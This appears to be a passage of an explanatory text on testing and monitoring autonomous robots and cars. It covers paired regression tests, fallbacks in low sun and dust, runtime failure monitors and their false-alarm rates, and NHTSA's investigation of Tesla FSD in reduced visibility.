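The average injury rate is the right measure for deciding whether replacing human drivers with self-driving cars reduces injuries overall, provided the future mix of roads and weather resembles the past. Evidence about a particular condition has to include how often the cars encountered it and how often they failed. It should also include failures that hurt nobody, since a car can respond incorrectly to road workers without hitting anyone.

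### Checking that the fix has not made ordinary driving worse

A repair can cause new failures. A car that slows down whenever it detects a possible work zone may also brake for a row of cones beside the road, even with fast traffic behind it. A yard robot trained on hundreds of drives in low sun might learn to stop for any bright patch on the ground, even in the path of a forklift.

To check for this, the engineer runs the old and new policies in the same ordinary situations, in simulation or on a marked course, and compares them pair by pair. Before the test, the owner sets the largest acceptable increase in failures. Suppose this is one percentage point, and the two policies complete 1,000 paired runs with these results:

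| | New policy succeeds | New policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old policy succeeds** | 972 | 8 |
| **Old policy fails** | 5 | 15 |

The old policy failed 20 times and the new one 23 times, an increase of 0.3 percentage points. Only the 13 runs in which the results differ contribute to the standard error, which is about √13/1,000, or 0.36 points. The 95% upper bound on the increase is 0.3 + 1.645 × 0.36, or about 0.9 points, so the new policy passes. If the engineer had tested each policy in a different set of 1,000 situations and got the same totals, the bound would have been about 1.4 points, and the owner could not have approved the new policy.

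Finding no statistically significant difference would not be enough to show that the gap has closed. With 20 runs per policy, a test could easily miss even a large increase in failures, so almost any change would pass. The upper bound avoids this problem because it is high when the test is small.

The comparison should include emergency stops and distance from people as well as failed deliveries, because a policy can keep the same success rate while making twice as many emergency stops or passing closer to people. It should also include the other critical cells, since extra training on low sun could worsen performance in dust. If the owner checks ten cells and raises an alarm for any result that would occur less than 5% of the time without a real change, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. An alarm in one cell is therefore a reason to run more tests there before rejecting the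 new policy.

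## Operating a robot where its training data are thin

By November, the yard robot's owner may have only six usable drives into low sun when the plan calls for 30, and the parcels still have to be moved. The owner can keep the robot from operating in low sun, add a sensor that low sun doesn't affect, or have the robot slow down, hand control to a person, or stop. Several of these choices work only if the robot detects low sun in time.

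### Choosing a fallback

Excluding low sun from the operational design domain works well because an almanac gives the sun's position in advance, so the owner can schedule routes around it. The owner can't schedule around dust clouds, so the robot still needs a fallback in case it encounters one partway across the yard. Exclusion also means giving up some service, as Waymo did when it stopped driving on freeways.

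An added sensor has to keep working when the camera doesn't. Automotive radar uses wavelengths of about 4 millimetres, far larger than a dust grain, so its signal passes through most dust and fog, and sunlight hardly affects it. But it gives a coarse picture and gets a much weaker echo from a person than from a truck. Suppose the camera misses 30% of people in low sun and the radar misses 10%. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person in 3% of cases. To get this benefit, the robot has to brake when either sensor detects an obstacle, so it also stops for false alarms from both. In a yard, a fixed camera with the sun behind it can also send the robot the positions of people.

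Slowing down helps as long as the robot can still detect people at some distance d. It must be able to stop within that distance, less a safety margin m:

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d − m

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, a deceleration of 2 m/s² and a margin of half a metre, a robot that detects people at 10 metres can drive at up to 5.2 m/s. If dust cuts the detection distance to 1.5 metres, the limit falls to 1.2 m/s. If wet ground also halves the deceleration, the limit falls to 1.0 m/s. If the robot can't detect people at all, no speed is safe.

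Handing control to a person takes time. If a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel, a car at 108 km/h travels 150 metres before the driver has control. In glare, the person taking over from a robot may have to be in the yard with it, because a remote operator sees only the image from the robot's own camera.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a good last resort for a slow robot in a quiet corner of a yard, but it is dangerous where nearby drivers expect the robot to keep moving. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two freeway crashes in which Tesla cars reportedly came to a complete stop before the impact while the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system was active. In the yard, the low sun that blinds the robot's camera may also dazzle the forklift driver behind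 it, who may then not see that the robot has stopped. Some robots also can't simply switch off. A two-legged robot falls if it cuts the power to its joints, and a drone has to keep flying to stay in one place.

The owner needs a fallback for each place and condition where training data are thin. In low sun, the robot could turn until the sun is out of the image and then drive to a marked bay by a route that doesn't face it. In dust, it could wait for the cloud to clear. Waiting is a poor response to glare, because a robot that stops while facing the sun may get no usable image until sunset.

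### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor is software that watches a running robot and signals when its inputs or behaviour leave the range it can handle. Many monitors measure how far the current situation is from the training data in the policy's own embedding, as RoboART does with edited photographs. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, built such a monitor for vision-language-action models:

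1. After training, the engineer passes the training data through the policy once and records the features in its last layer. From these, a program calculates the mean μ and the covariance Σ, which describes how much the features vary and which of them vary together.
2. While the robot runs, the monitor calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance of the current features f from the training data: D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).
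3. The engineer sets a threshold using successful runs that were not in the training data.
4. When the distance exceeds the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and the robot carries out its fallback.

The covariance keeps naturally variable features from dominating D². If a feature typically varies by 10 units and is now 20 from its mean, it adds 4. An uncorrelated feature that typically varies by 1 unit and is now 5 from its mean adds 25.

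Many detectors set their threshold with conformal prediction, which ranks a new run's score among those of earlier runs. For example, *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) takes the highest score from each of 19 successful runs and uses the highest of those 19 as the threshold. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm.

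That 5% is an average over many possible sets of 19 runs. With any one set, the true false-alarm rate has a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) of being above 10%. A 1% rate needs at least 99 successful runs, and a 0.1% rate needs at least 999.

The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. The guarantee for a threshold set on summer drives does not extend to autumn, when long shadows may raise the scores of safe drives. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether training and calibrating a detector on altered scenes makes it more robust to such changes. Even under constant conditions, this kind of threshold limits false alarms but not missed failures.

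An unfamiliar scene doesn't always lead to failure. A general-purpose policy often meets new tasks and can do some of them, as *SAFE* (2025) points out. *SAFE* therefore trains a small network on the policy's features from both successful and failed runs. In simulated tests on unfamiliar tasks, its best version scored 78.0 on average at separating failures from successes, compared with 67.5 for Mahalanobis distance and 50 for guessing. The drawback is that someone has to collect failed runs first.

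### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of drives with blinding glare and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. If such glare occurs in one drive in a thousand, 100,000 drives would give these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blinding glare** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **No blinding glare** | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%. The general formula is Bayes' rule, which Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, apply to robot failures:

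P(failure | alarm) = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Here π is the share of runs that fail, TPR is the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm, and FPR is the share of successful runs that trigger one. In the glare example, π is the share of drives with blinding glare.

At 250 drives a day, the yard would have about ten false alarms and one correct alarm every four days. With so many false alarms, an operator may start ignoring them all. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%, and setting such a threshold by the conformal method would take over 1,000 successful runs.

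Using other information is easier. For example, the robot can calculate when the sun is low and in front of it. If one in ten drives in those conditions has blinding glare, and the monitor's error rates stay the same, 91% of its alarms on those drives are correct.

The response to an alarm should also depend on how often alarms are false. Slowing down for ten seconds a few times a day wastes almost no time, while a sudden stop in front of a forklift could do more harm than the glare. But unnecessary braking isn't always a serious hazard. NHTSA closed a four-year-old inquiry into unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

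### Detection rates on real robot arms

Seligmann and colleagues' full detector combines the embedding distance with a check on whether the policy's successive plans agree. The policy predicts a sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then predicts again, so successive plans overlap. Large, persistent differences between the overlapping parts suggest that something is wrong. The detector raises an alarm if either measure exceeds its threshold.

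The team tested it on two policies, with about 80 real runs of each policy per task, and set the thresholds from 20 successful runs. The table gives the share of failures detected at any point in a run and the share of successful runs with a false alarm. It omits a sixth task, for which the paper gives identical figures for both policies, probably by mistake.

| Task | X-VLA: detected | X-VLA: false alarms | π0.5: detected | π0.5: false alarms |
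|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52% | 0% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer | 96% | 7% | 69% | 33% |
| Kitchen | 100% | 14% | 89% | 12% |
| Stack T | 89% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer | 92% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

Embedding distance alone was much less reliable. It detected 96% of X-VLA's failures on the drawer task but only 7% on the blocks task, and 1% of π0.5's failures in the kitchen. With only 20 calibration runs, one unusual run can raise the threshold so far that the monitor misses most failures.

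Some of the false-alarm rates are also based on very few runs. The paper's accuracy figures imply that X-VLA succeeded in only about 2% of the Stack T test runs, so its 0% false-alarm rate there probably comes from a single successful run. Even the good result for X-VLA on the drawer task would be hard to use on a reliable robot, because if the robot failed once in a thousand runs, only 1.4% of the alarms would signal a real failure.

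Podolinsky and colleagues tested whether alarms come early enough to prevent a failure. They trained a small network, VLA-TuG, on the features of a policy that controlled a real arm, using 399 runs, 254 of them failures, across eight tasks. On familiar tasks, the network detected 47.6% of failures by the time they became apparent, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. On tasks left out of its training, it detected 25.8%. Random alarms would score 20% at most, so the network gave little useful warning on unfamiliar tasks.

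In simulation, the team could guarantee that at least 58% to 71% of alarms were right, depending on the settings. But about 58% of the runs in its calibration data failed, so random alarms would have been right about 58% of the time. With the same error rates and one failure in a thousand runs, even the 71% guarantee would fall to about 0.2%. On the real arm, the team had too few successful runs to guarantee both error rates.

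Other detectors are set to accept frequent false alarms. *Foresight* (2026) uses a nominal false-alarm rate of 10% on a real arm, which would mean about 25 false alarms a day in the yard. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot-arm safety, calls interventions triggered by uncertainty "immature". Seligmann and colleagues also warn against relying solely on their detector around people. The detector can miss a policy that is confidently wrong, because the policy's features and plans don't look unusual.

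### The Tesla low-visibility investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while a human driver remains responsible for watching the road. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to warn the driver when the cameras' view deteriorates.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crash reports. On 18 March 2026, it closed the preliminary phase and upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, in two documents both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). An engineering analysis can lead to a recall but is not itself a finding of a defect.

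| | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 17 October 2024 | 18 March 2026 |
| Estimated vehicles | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 9 | 9, with six more incidents under review |
| Injuries | 1 | 1 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |

Press figures differ from the regulator's. For example, E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* gives two injuries and one death, while the regulator's table lists one injury but two "injury incidents", presumably because the fatal crash also counts as an injury incident.

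The fatal crash happened in Arizona on 28 November 2023. A Model Y using FSD hit a 71-year-old woman who had left her car to direct traffic after an accident in sun glare, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026). Tesla settled the family's lawsuit in 2026 on undisclosed terms.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, in which FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

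Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and updated versions. Tesla has also said publicly that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. IT之家 reports that the company says it has improved its camera hardware and software.

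NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, asks Tesla for much of the evidence needed to judge the monitor:

- how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust its training, validation and test data contained
- how often it was right and wrong, with separate counts of missed cases and false alarms
- how long it takes to recognise a condition, alert the driver and disengage
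- how changes to reduce false braking affected its ability to detect poor visibility
- why a 2024 update changed one alert from red to yellow and removed its chime

The letter also asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us" and public statements such as Elon Musk's post that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. An AI-generated article by 试驾备忘录 (2026), *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, still described the investigation as open on 5 December, but this is weak evidence of its official status.

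Nine crashes don't give a failure rate, because nobody has published how far these cars drove in glare, fog or dust. The mileage requested in the letter is broken down by driving mode, but not by visibility. The count may also be too low. Tesla told the regulator that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently.

### What more training data could fix

A driver-assistance system needs to detect the vehicle ahead through glare and to recognise when its cameras can't. More training data could help with both, but only where the images contain the necessary information.

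| Problem | Could more data fix it? |
|---|---|
| A person is faint but still distinguishable in the pixel values | Probably |
| The monitor doesn't recognise glare or dust | Often, because a badly degraded image looks different from a clear one |
| The warning comes too late | Partly, if earlier images show the condition developing |
| The person and the sky behind them both saturate their pixels | No |
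| Dense dust blocks all useful light from the person | No |

A camera facing the sun may fail to capture a pedestrian, but the large white patch in its image is easy to detect. Counting saturated pixels would identify many such images without any training, and the system could then slow down or warn the driver.

The owner can find out which problem the yard robot has by placing a dummy in front of the low sun and inspecting the camera's raw values. If the dummy differs from its background by more than the camera's noise, more recordings may help. If the dummy and background are both at the maximum value, the owner needs a different exposure, a camera with a wider brightness range or another kind of sensor. Similarly, Tesla's claimed photon-counting method, if it uses raw sensor values, could recover detail that image processing removes, but not detail from a saturated pixel.

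NHTSA's letter includes a post in which Tesla argues that FSD can react safely to any scenario, however rare, because the fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. Over that distance, some car probably encounters each condition, but that doesn't show that the examples reached the training data, that they were labeled correctly, or that the camera recorded enough to learn from.

### Turning alarms into training data

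Every alarm or stop can also trigger the saving of a clip, and any operator takeover adds a correction, so these events can help fill the gaps in the training data that made them necessary. Labelling the clips can be cheap. Podolinsky and colleagues used a vision-language model to label each failed run for about one cent, and their monitor trained in under seven seconds. A person should still check the labels for safety-critical cases.

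False alarms are useful too, because they show which harmless changes trigger the monitor. Missed cases are harder to find because no alarm marks them, so the owner has to look for them in incident reports and a random sample of ordinary drives.

After retraining the policy, the engineer also has to recalculate the monitor's mean, covariance and threshold, because the policy's features have changed. Once the training data include 30 drives into low sun, that condition is closer to the data, so the recalculated monitor raises fewer alarms there even if the policy still misses people. The owner should therefore keep the restriction on low sun until the new policy has passed its tests in that condition.
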